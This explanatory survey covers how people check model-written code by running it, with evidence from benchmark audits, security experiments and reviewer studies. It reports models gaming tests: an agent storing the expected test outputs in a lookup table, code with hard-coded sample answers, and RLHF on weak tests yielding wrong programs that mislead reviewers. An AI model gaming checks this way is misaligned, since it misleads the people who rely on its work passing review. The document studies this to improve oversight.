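# Execution-assisted human review of model-written code

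## What is execution-assisted review, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In execution-assisted review, a person runs a program that a language model has written and judges how it behaves, with or without reading the source. Programmers have long tested each other's work this way, but now a model writes the code and an automatic verifier, either a test suite or a second model, accepts or rejects it before a person reviews it. The reviewer receives a program that has already passed and must decide whether the verifier was right to accept it as correct.

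METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment close to this situation. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review 296 model-written patches. The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with tests that grade each fix. The maintainers had no tests to run, and METR told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader. Even after a correction for noise in their decisions, they would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. The noise was large, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged. They rejected some of the model-written patches over style, so the rejection rate does not show how often the tests were wrong, but they rejected others because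 the patches did not fix the problem or broke something else.

A reviewer needs an oracle to call a program wrong. An oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a given input, such as a written specification, a trusted reference program, or a person who knows what the program is for. False acceptance means calling wrong code correct, and false rejection means calling correct code wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that a checker accepts. The more common term "false positive" is best avoided because researchers use it for both errors. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses it for a wrong solution that passes the tests, while *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses it for a reported defect that does not exist.

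### A small program with a false comment

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string. If several pairs tie, the function must return the one that comes first in the alphabet. The string has at least two letters, all lowercase, and overlapping pairs count separately, so "aaa" contains "aa" twice. A model produces this:

```python
def most_frequent_pair(s):
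    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(s) - 1):
        pair = s[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1

    # Pick the most frequent pair; ties are resolved alphabetically
    best, best_count = "", 0
    for pair, n in counts.items():
        if n >= best_count:
            best, best_count = pair, n
    return best
```

The comment is false. Python goes through `counts` in the order the pairs first appeared, and `>=` lets a later pair replace an earlier one with the same count. The function therefore returns the last tied pair, regardless of alphabetical order. For "banana", the counts are 1 for "ba", 2 for "an" and 2 for "na", so the function should return "an" but returns "na".

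Now suppose that the test suite has three cases: "abab" should give "ab", "aaab" should give "aa", and "nanan" should give "an". The function passes them all. Only "nanan" has a tie, and because "an" appears after "na", the last tied pair is also the right one. The obvious repair is to change `>=` to `>`, which gives the right answer on "banana" but makes the function return the first tied pair, so it fails on "nanan". A correct version uses `>` and goes through the pairs in sorted order.

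The task comes from *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment on live displays of running code. One of the model's suggestions in that experiment included such a comment.

### Why a pass can be wrong

The three tests above are weak because they leave out the inputs that would expose the fault. Professional test suites can have the same weakness. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used models to generate stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 patches from the top thirty systems on its leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. One task concerned how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password must arrive as text, so the code must convert a password stored as, say, a number. The original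 test tried only a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. The 19.78% may be too high, because a generated test can be too strict, for instance by demanding the exact error message of the reference fix. Yu and colleagues used a model to look for such tests and loosen them, but some may have survived.

Tests can also enforce a misreading of the task. The Qwen Team describes tests for behaviour unrelated to the task description, and tests whose expected output included a typing error from the original program. Some task descriptions pointed to private Slack discussions that the coding model could not open. Models make similar mistakes when they write tests. Of 100 invalid model-written tests examined in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), 28 checked for behaviour that was not in the specification, and another 15 came from misunderstanding what the function should do.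 Such a test will usually reject correct code. It matters more to a reviewer when a model writes both the program and its tests, because the same misreading can then affect both. If the model had taken "alphabetically" to mean that the later letter wins, it could have written a test that expects "na" for "banana", and the faulty function would pass that too.

A third cause is that the code may work on the tests and little else. A coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, can often see tests while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that checked each feature separately and held-out tests that used the same features in combination. One agent, told to build a C compiler, stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. It passed 97% of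 the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure around the agent selected the table because its visible score was higher.

Such blatant exploits were rare. Far more often, the agents built features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A reviewer can expose the lookup table by trying any new C program, but will see the database fail only by using its features together.

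Stronger models do not clearly solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests, but no model closed the gap. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which sets tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found that stronger models generally cheated more. These findings could both be true, since a more capable model may build more of the real program where possible and also be better at exploiting the tests otherwise.

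### What a second model can miss

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the work. The value of that check depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first, and there is evidence on both sides. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. That evidence came mostly from multiple-choice questions, but results on code are similar. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson showed that programs written separately to the same specification still failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated their experiment with 48 agent-written programs and counted 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if faults were independent. Clusters of shared failures spanned different agents and programming languages.

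That experiment concerns models that write code, and the errors of models that judge code may overlap less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check coding work against lists of requirements, and on average their sets of errors overlapped by only 20.6%. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of model-written code and text. One review by the original model in a fresh session plus one by a different model matched only 56.7% of the errors, though this was more than the 42.7% matched by two reviews by the original model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song's figures need care because the paper has a single author and reports gaps in the session records.

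A second model can also run code, but a human reviewer may have the advantage of knowing what the program is for. The Qwen Team argues that every automatic check is a stand-in for human intent, and that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Running the program is a practical way to find such a counterexample. A reviewer who did not set the task has less of this advantage because they work from the same written description as the model.

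### The formats

Execution-assisted review comes in five main formats. They differ in who picks the inputs and in where the oracle comes from.

| Format | Who chooses the input | Who supplies the oracle | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running supplied examples | Whoever wrote the examples, sometimes the model | The same person or model, through the expected outputs | Behaviour on all other inputs |
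| Writing tests | The reviewer | The reviewer, working from the specification | Cases the reviewer did not think of |
| Fuzzing against a property | A generator program | Whoever states the property, ideally the reviewer | Faults that the property permits; inputs the generator rarely makes |
| Inspecting traces or live values | The reviewer, or whoever supplied the example | The reviewer's idea of what each step should do | Paths that the chosen input does not take |
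| Using the finished program | The reviewer, by typing and clicking | The reviewer's expectations as a user | Internal values and rarely used functions |

Rerunning the supplied examples of the letter-pair function confirms that all three pass but reveals little else. The confirmation is still useful, because *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a benchmark's recorded verdict can misrepresent the test run behind it. A reviewer who writes new tests has to think of testing a tie, choose an input such as "banana", count its letter pairs and work out that the function should return "an". The reviewer can also make mistakes in this process, and a miscount can lead them to reject correct code.

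In fuzzing, a generator rather than a person chooses the inputs. It makes thousands of strings, and the computer checks each output against a property, a statement that must hold for every valid input. If the property omits the requirement that the code violates, fuzzing will miss the fault however many inputs it tries. The faulty function satisfies "the returned pair occurs in the string" and "no other pair occurs more often" on every input. Only a property about ties, such as "no equally frequent pair comes earlier in the alphabet", fails on "banana". *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

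If a second program for the same task exists, differential testing can be used instead of the property. The computer runs both programs on the same inputs and reports where the outputs differ. A person then has to decide which output is right, which can be hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports an audit of 877 patches that had passed their tests. Generated differential tests flagged 260 whose behaviour differed suspiciously from that of the reference fix. People examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. A difference in behaviour may come from a fault in the new patch, an accident of the reference, or a case that nobody specified.

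An execution trace records the steps a program took and the values its variables held. Live displays show the same information beside the code while the reviewer edits it, as in the editor Ferdowsi and colleagues built. On the input "banana", the reviewer would see two pairs with a count of 2 and `best` changing from "an" to "na". This can make reviewers consider ties even if they had not thought to test one. However, the input must contain a tie, and on a long input the line that shows the change may be among hundreds of others.

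In the last format, reviewers try the program as its users will. In *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), people gave a request to two anonymous models, ran and clicked through both results, edited the code if they liked, and voted for the one they preferred. In one example, both models wrote plausible source code for a photo gallery, and it was clear only on screen that one gallery worked properly and the other fell short. A vote records a preference, which is looser than a verdict on correctness, and a wrong result can look good on screen. For example, if someone types "hello" into a page built on the letter-pair function, it shows "lo". The answer should be "el" because every pair in "hello" occurs once, but few people would stop to work that out.

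### Two meanings of independence

In one sense, a check on model-written code is "independent" if the reviewer's verdict does not rest on what the model wrote about its own work, whether in comments, a summary or the agent transcript (the log of what the agent did and reported). Running the code helps because code that outputs "na" does so whatever its comments say. It helps only partly if the model also picked the example or supplied the expected answer.

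The other requirement is that the reviewer's misses be statistically independent of the automatic verifier's. Among wrong programs, a miss by the verifier must not make a miss by the reviewer more likely. This requirement is harder to meet because the reviewer sees only programs that the verifier has passed. If both overlook the same kinds of fault, the reviewer will miss a larger share of the wrong programs that get past the verifier than of wrong programs in general, and multiplying the two miss rates will understate how often both fail.

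Either kind can occur without the other. A reviewer who never reads the comment and tests the function on "abab" and "aaab" is not influenced by the model's account, but misses the same cases as the test suite. Another reviewer reads the comment, believes it, tries "banana" only because the comment mentions "ties", and finds the fault that the tests missed.

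## How well do people judge model-written code without systematic testing?

Programmers who can run a model's code do not always run it in a way that reveals its flaws. Security flaws are a good example, because a program can do everything its user asks and still let an attacker in. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people small programming tasks, let them run their code, and afterwards asked how secure they thought their answers were.

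### Insecure answers and misplaced confidence

Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates. The rest were graduate students and professional programmers, and none needed security knowledge to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant and 14 to work without one. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Participants with the assistant typed requests into a separate panel and copied whatever they wanted into their program. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours.

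Two of the researchers listed the mistakes in all the answers and ranked them by severity to define "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure" for each task. Two raters then graded every answer, with good agreement. They graded correctness separately, so an answer could work as requested and still be insecure. The researchers discarded a sixth task because its wording was too vague. The table gives the results for the other five, combining correct and incorrect answers in each security class.

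| Task | Secure answers: with assistant / without | Insecure answers: with assistant / without | A typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% / 43% | 52% / 14% | A trivial cipher |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% / 21% | 0% / 0% | Weak random numbers |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 12% / 29% | 73% / 50% | Paths that lead out of the directory |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% / 50% | 36% / 21% | Database commands hidden in the input |
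| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% / 14% | 33% / 43% | Numbers too large for the code to handle |

The remaining answers were partially secure or impossible to grade, for instance because they did not run.

On the encryption task, participants with the assistant were more likely to use a trivial cipher, such as swapping each letter for another. For signing, the assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure. On the file task, its code typically checked only that a path began with "/safedir", the permitted directory. That check also accepts "/safedir/../secrets", which leads outside the directory because the two dots mean "go up one level". For the database task, the assistant often pasted the user's input straight into a command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The C task gave mixed results, partly because many participants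 struggled to get C code out of the assistant.

These differences are less certain than they look in the table. One person in the unassisted group accounts for seven percentage points, and on the signing task the comparison is between one secure answer out of 33 with the assistant and three out of 14 without it. For the database task, Perry and colleagues write that only 7% of the unassisted group produced code open to attack, and they report a significant difference based on that figure. Their own breakdown of the answers gives 21%, which would make the difference not significant. When they pooled the five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

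On every task, including the four where it gave fewer secure answers, the assisted group agreed more strongly on average with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" than the unassisted group did. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Participants who trusted the assistant more also tended to give less secure answers. On the file task, assisted participants with insecure answers rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers, although only four assisted participants gave fully secure answers.

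The code's appearance may be part of the reason. Someone who invents their own cipher probably suspects that it is makeshift, whereas the assistant's code calls real libraries and looks professional. One participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions".

### What an ordinary run would have shown

Some participants did test their code. One received a signing function that lacked an import statement and used the error message to fix it. This participant then wrote tests, which passed, but the submitted answer used weak random numbers. Another tested the assistant's number-formatting function but didn't discover that the function allocated too little memory for its result and failed on some integers. Others put testing off, including one who said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

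Running the code on well-chosen inputs would have exposed several of these flaws, though ordinary inputs would have exposed few. The faulty file function correctly opens "/safedir/notes.txt", but it also opens "/safedir/../secrets". A reviewer who tries the second path needs no special oracle to recognize the fault, because the task forbids opening files outside the directory. The database function works for an ordinary name but goes wrong on one that contains a quotation mark and a command. The letter-pair function also looks correct until someone tries a string with the right kind of tie.

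Weak random numbers are harder to catch because every signature the program produces is valid. A reviewer would have to know that the library is unsafe, or look it up. The memory fault can also go unnoticed, because a C program that writes one character too many may keep running normally. Finding the fault by running the code usually takes a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory.

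The experiment is seriously limited as evidence on review because participants wrote programs with an assistant rather than auditing finished ones. An insecure answer therefore reflects both the assistant suggesting a flaw and the person missing it, so we can't calculate a false acceptance rate from the results. Participants were also judging their own work. A reviewer new to the code might be more suspicious, or might know less about what it has to do. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had suggested. This suggests that scrutiny helped, but people who knew more about security may simply have rewritten more.

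### Why an experiment in C found less harm

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect on security. It analysed code from 58 students who wrote up to 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, where memory errors are easy to make and often dangerous. Half of the students received suggestions in the editor from code-cushman-001, a weaker model than the one Perry and colleagues used. All the students had two weeks and a set of basic tests they could run with a single command. Three of the researchers then read the submissions without knowing which group each came from, and spent 66 person-hours marking the flaws.

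The study tested whether the assistant raised the number of flaws per line by more than 10%, a margin taken from medical trials. For severe flaws in functions that compiled, it ruled out such an increase (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average was 22% lower.

That average depends on counting flaws per line. Assisted students wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines against 248, so the same number of flaws would give them a lower rate. Counted per function that passed the tests, severe flaws were slightly more common with the assistant, at 2.24 compared with 2.14. The assistant therefore seems to have made little difference either way.

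The size of those two numbers matters more to a reviewer than the gap between them. These functions had passed the tests the students could run, yet still contained more than two severe flaws each. One student submitted, unchanged, a suggestion that wrote a shopping item's description into a block of memory without checking that it would fit. The function passed the basic tests, but a long enough item name would make it write past the end of the block.

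Several differences between the two experiments could explain their results. Perry and colleagues point to the programming language, since their own C task was the only one that showed no sign of harm. Time could matter too, as people can reconsider their code more over two weeks than in two hours. The assistants also influenced the code to different degrees. A single suggestion could supply a whole Python answer, including the library on which its security depended. In the C experiment, suggestions were at most 64 tokens, about 250 characters, and students typed 60% of the code themselves.

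The students also made many of the same mistakes as the model. Sandoval and colleagues traced 63% of the assisted group's flaws to code the students had typed and 36% to suggestions, roughly matching the share of code that came from each. The most common flaw, which both groups often made, was failing to check whether a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) pointed to anything. An assistant does less harm to security when people would have made the same mistakes without it.

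There is little sign that the students filtered out the model's mistakes. Twenty-four of the assisted programs kept a reference to an item's name instead of copying the name, which can leave a program using memory it has already freed. In 17 of those programs, the flaw first appeared in a suggestion from the model. Sandoval and colleagues also had the model write whole programs on its own and audited five of them. Functions that passed the basic tests averaged 2.39 severe flaws, not much more than the assisted students' 2.24. The comparison is rough because it rests on 18 functions and the students' total includes flaws of their own.

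The exit questionnaire in this experiment collected only demographic data, so it doesn't show whether the assisted students were also overconfident. Both experiments used early models that are now obsolete, so their rates of insecure code don't describe current models. The problem with ordinary runs could well persist with newer models, because it comes from the inputs people choose.

### How people go about checking

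Researchers have less often asked people to judge finished code. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (Szych and Schwerk, 2026) drew on 43 papers about code generation and its evaluation and found that few involved human judges. One of those few used a single master's student, who rated each solution from 1 to 5. Szych and Schwerk had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each write a complete program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences, and asked volunteer developers to review the results. The developers raised many points that correctness tests would have missed, especially about whether the code was ready for production. But their reviews were opinions on quality and give little evidence of how often a developer would accept a wrong program.

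Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, used an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor, to write parts of three small Java programs. They chose prompts that led it to produce 12 bugs. They then gave 28 people, mostly students, 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and the editor logged their actions. The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code.

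Participants who knew that a model wrote the code repaired 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for those who did not know (p = 0.042). Of the 14 who did not know, 11 said afterwards that the possibility had not occurred to them. The informed group also reported more effort. Knowing the code's origin seems to have made people check harder, though with 14 people in each group the size of the effect is uncertain.

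This is some evidence that people don't become less careful just because they hear that a model wrote something. Participants here were asked to find out what was wrong, whereas those in Perry and colleagues' study wanted the assistant's help in finishing a task. A reviewer's instructions may therefore affect over-reliance as much as the origin of the code does.

Even so, the informed group failed to repair more than 40% of the bugs, although the programs were small and the participants knew they had to check them. Some participants may have found a bug but been unable to fix it, which also counted as a failure. Every piece of code contained bugs, so the experiment does not show how often people would reject correct code.

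Participants routinely ran the code, about 7.5 times per task, often after adding lines to print intermediate values. They used the debugger, which pauses a program to let the user step through it, only about 2.4 times. They read the code just as routinely, and 11 of the 28 said they went through all of it before looking for the cause of a bug.

One of the Java programs had to find the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers, and Copilot had written the answers to the sample cases directly into the code. Running those samples would not have revealed the problem, as with the C compiler that looked up its test outputs in a table. The fixed numbers confused four participants when they read the code. One first thought the numbers had a special meaning, then realised they were the example output.

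The eye tracker showed that participants often looked back and forth between the code and its comments. This was a reasonable check because most of the comments were the researchers' own prompts, so participants were comparing the code with a description of the task. It would work poorly for the letter-pair function, whose false comment came from the model. Some participants also had Copilot write new comments to help them understand the code they were checking. A reviewer who believes such a comment is relying on a model's account of the code, even if they never saw what the model originally wrote about it.

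*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) analysed the coding sessions of 21 developers who worked with Copilot. According to the summary by Tang and colleagues, the developers spent 37.99% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, testing and debugging, and editing code. That total does not show how much time they spent running code, or how often they accepted a suggestion without checking it. Copilot then offered a few lines or a function at a time. Developers who use today's coding agents may receive a much larger change at once, along with the agent's report that its tests pass, so their habits could be quite different.

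### How well people understand code an assistant wrote for them

People who understand how a program works can better choose an input that breaks it. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people understood of the code they had just produced with an assistant. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each completed one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes per task. The tasks were small but realistic, such as adding features to a game of Snake or writing a program to manage a wish list.

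After each task, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model generate questions about the participant's own code. A question might ask where the program calculated the total length of each game, or how it compared two dates and why the participant had chosen that method. The researchers threw out 120 of the 1,170 questions, mostly for being trivial or nonsensical, and graded the answers themselves. Participants could look at their code while they answered, but could not ask an assistant or search the web.

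Participants' median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. They understood the result somewhat less well with AI, with a median of 87.5% correct answers compared with 100% without it. After adjustment for experience, task, program length and other factors, AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.8). The effect was in the same direction when the researchers analyzed only each person's first task, which ruled out carryover from earlier tasks.

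The loss was real but modest, and most people could still explain most of their code. None of the questions was about whether the code was correct, so a participant could answer them all and still miss a bug. The participants had also just spent up to 75 minutes on the program, which gave them an advantage over a reviewer who opens it for the first time.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured understanding rather than confidence, so their results don't show whether the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues reported persists with newer assistants. People who understand the code less would find it harder to notice when they are overconfident. But if newer assistants are right more often, more of that confidence will be justified. Neither experiment can show which effect is larger.

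The biggest loss of understanding came on a task in which master's students wrote a test suite for a program that manages films. Their median completion score was 100 with AI and 42.5 without it. But students who used AI answered only 55% of questions about the tests correctly on average, compared with 93% for students who wrote the tests themselves. These averages come from about a dozen students in total, so the exact figures mean little. Students were asked, for example, which faults could go unnoticed if a particular test were missing, which a reviewer needs to know to judge how far to trust a passing result.

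## What happens when reviewers write and run their own tests?

Reviewers who write their own tests don't have to rely on the model's explanation of its code, but their verdict is only as reliable as those tests. The most direct evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which ten people judged programs a model wrote before and after a further round of training. The reviewers had ten minutes to write and run as many tests as they could. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from the earlier version of the model and 47.9% of those from the later one.

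### Ten reviewers, two versions of a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train on an automatic stand-in for them. Wen and colleagues suspected that a model trained this way would exploit weaknesses that the stand-in shares with human raters. They tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems.

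For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to build a stand-in for reviewers, so they ran a pilot study to see how reviewers worked. The reviewers mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated values such as large integers. The researchers then built a reward that imitated this habit. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic tasks with an average of 34 tests each. For each problem, the researchers picked the two tests that the starting model's programs passed most often and rewarded the model only when its program passed both. No person rated anything during this training, so despite the paper's title, the programming half was closer to training on test results than to training on human feedback.

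The starting model was a seven-billion-parameter version of Deepseek-Coder that the researchers had first trained to imitate the reference solutions. The reviewers were computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python well, and some had done competitive programming. Wen and colleagues hired 20, gave each of them ten practice programs, and kept ten of the students. They dropped people whose answers looked like ChatGPT's or who wrote careless tests, such as tests with wrongly formatted input that made a program look faulty.

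In the main experiment, each reviewer received a problem and a program without knowing which version of the model had written it, and never judged the same problem twice. The web page blocked copying to keep reviewers from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Reviewers rated their confidence in the program on a five-point scale from certainly wrong to certainly correct, and the researchers counted a rating of 75% or 100% as acceptance. A program counted as correct if it passed every APPS test for its problem.

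| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The first row covers only problems on which both versions of the model failed, which keeps the comparison fair. Lack of effort does not explain the change, since reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, wrote slightly more tests for them, and varied those tests more. But both average times are close to the 600-second limit, so many reviewers probably had little time left to try another idea.

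The training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but reviewers accepted 14.3 percentage points more of them, and the reviewers' overall error rate rose by 14.4 points. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the additional mistakes must have come from accepting incorrect programs rather than rejecting correct ones.

The reviewers seem to have had some doubts about the wrong programs they accepted from the trained model, since they more often chose 75% confidence than 100%. The payment scheme gave them little reason to choose "unsure" instead. That answer earned $2, while an answer at 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, so they lost no money by guessing. Both false acceptance rates may be lower in ordinary work, where a doubtful reviewer can hold a program back or ask for more time. But the payment scheme can't easily account for the difference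 between the rates, because it was the same for both versions of the model.

### How wrong programs got past the tests

Wen and colleagues read the reviewers' verdicts and explanations to see what had changed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all four tests that the reviewer wrote, and the reviewer marked it as certainly correct, although it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem failed the reviewer's first test, but it was also much worse and passed none of the APPS tests.

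Another pair of programs makes a better comparison because they were about equally bad. The starting model's program passed 34.2% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 44.7%. The starting model's program failed the first test its reviewer wrote, while the trained model's passed three reviewer-written tests, including that one.

The model had never seen any of these tests, but a program that handles the easiest cases will pass most easy tests, whoever writes them. This could happen without the model trying to mislead people, because the training favoured programs that got two easy cases right and gave no credit for handling other cases.

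The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The starting model's program was clear enough that its reviewer saw a condition was missing and rejected it without running any tests. The trained model's program had such tangled control flow that its reviewer gave up on understanding it and wrote three tests instead. The program passed all three, and the reviewer accepted it.

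Reviewers often began by scanning for expressions that might reach past the end of a list, but this shortcut stopped working on the trained model's programs. In one problem, a cinema clerk sells 25-ruble tickets to a line of people, each holding a single bill of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no change, and the program must decide whether everyone can buy a ticket in order. The starting model's program looked one and two places back in the line without checking that those places existed, which the reviewer spotted easily. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such clue and passed all five of the reviewer's tests.

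A hard case in this problem is a line of customers that leaves the clerk with enough money but in the wrong bills. After customers pay with 25, 25, 50 and 50, the clerk holds two 50s and cannot give 75 in change to someone with a 100. A reviewer who tests only short lines with obvious answers won't reach this case.

Because the researchers selected these cases, the examples show ways that reviewers can accept a wrong program, but not how common each one is. The measurements of helper functions and complexity cover many more programs. Even for those programs, the researchers didn't vary readability separately from the ability to pass easy tests, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the rise in false acceptance.

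### How predictable hand-written tests are

Wen and colleagues measured how closely their two-test reward matched the reviewers' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Different reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other only slightly more, at 0.63. The full set of APPS tests, which defined the right answer, correlated with human verdicts at 0.49.

Two easy tests therefore predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer did, and better than whether the program was actually correct. This is discouraging if we hope human review will differ in kind from a weak test suite. It also suggests that adding a second reviewer who works the same way would help less than one might expect. But the figures don't prove that reviewers have the same blind spots. Two competent people will agree about a program that plainly works or plainly crashes,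 which raises the correlation even when they share no mistakes.

Classroom research shows more directly how alike people's tests are. *How do students test software units?* (Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues, 2021) summarises Edwards's study of the tests students submitted for a data-structures assignment. About 90% of the tests were the same. On average they exercised 95.4% of the branches in the code, which the students' grades depended on, yet they detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. Almost all the students tested only the "happy path", meaning ordinary input that should cause no problems. Bijlsma and colleagues add that earlier research found the same habit in professionals.

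Similar tests are a problem because a pass is evidence of correctness only to the extent that a wrong program would have failed. Suppose that half the programs a reviewer receives are wrong and that correct programs always pass. If 30% of the wrong programs also pass the reviewer's tests, a program that passes has a 23% chance of being wrong. If training raises that 30% to 90%, a program that passes has a 47% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer has learned almost nothing from running it. More tests of the same kind barely help, because most of the wrong programs that passed the first few will pass the rest too.

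### How far the result carries

Wen and colleagues trained their model on checks that imitated their own reviewers' habits. Some increase in false acceptance was therefore to be expected, and the 18-point increase does not estimate the effect of ordinary training. The experiment does show that training on weak checks can make a person's checks less effective, even when the person writes new ones.

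The researchers also trained a version that was rewarded only when its program passed all the APPS tests for a problem. On a subset of 160 of the 250 problems, its programs were correct more often, and its wrong programs misled reviewers far less. The weakness of the two tests, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to be the cause.

Developers do train models on test results, using suites that are more thorough than two easy tests but fall short of a perfect check. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined programs that had earned a reward during such training but appeared to be wrong. An audit confirmed that about 48% of them were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). In two other model families, the shares were 45% and 63%. Faulty tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so a model can learn from them consistently. Zhang did not ask people to judge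 the resulting code, so the study can't show whether such training misleads reviewers as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

The statistical evidence is weak. Nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs, and a test across reviewers gave p = 0.049, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05. That test covered the overall error rate, not false acceptance. With so few reviewers, a slightly different result from one of them could have pushed the p-value above the threshold.

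Another limit is that the model has seven billion parameters, which is small compared with the models people now use for coding. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, so reviewers have fewer to miss. But the wrong ones may fail only on unusual inputs, which reviewers rarely try. The experiment doesn't establish which effect is larger.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raise a more serious objection. They found that the original code cut the model's input short during training. In the question-answering half of the study, the model usually saw too little of the story to know the answer. When they supplied the full stories to a newer model and to the system that scored its answers, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat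 the part with human judges.

The programming half had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have rewarded dense programs, which would help explain why reviewers found the programs hard to read. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real human evaluation has the same weakness, but their paper does not mention the cuts.

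This objection weakens the claim about readability more than the claim about tests. A cap on length could push a model towards tangled code whatever its reward. It is less clear why a cap would make wrong programs good at passing easy tests in particular, which a reward for passing those tests would directly explain. The version trained on all the tests is also evidence against the cap being the main cause, if Wen and colleagues trained it under the same limits, as they probably did. Rerunning the programming experiment with the cuts removed and new human reviewers would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so.

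Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about execution-assisted review. It had no group that could only read the code, so the results don't show whether running tests made reviewers better or worse than reading alone would have. The reviewers also judged a mix of programs, not just those an automatic verifier had already accepted. Easy tests should be even less useful on accepted programs because the easy failures are gone.

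*Observing Without Doing* (2025), a more recent study, offers indirect evidence. It asked 14 students how they verified code from a model, and the most common answer was to run and test it, ahead of reading it line by line. That makes the choice of tests important, but the study relied on what students said, not on how well their tests worked.

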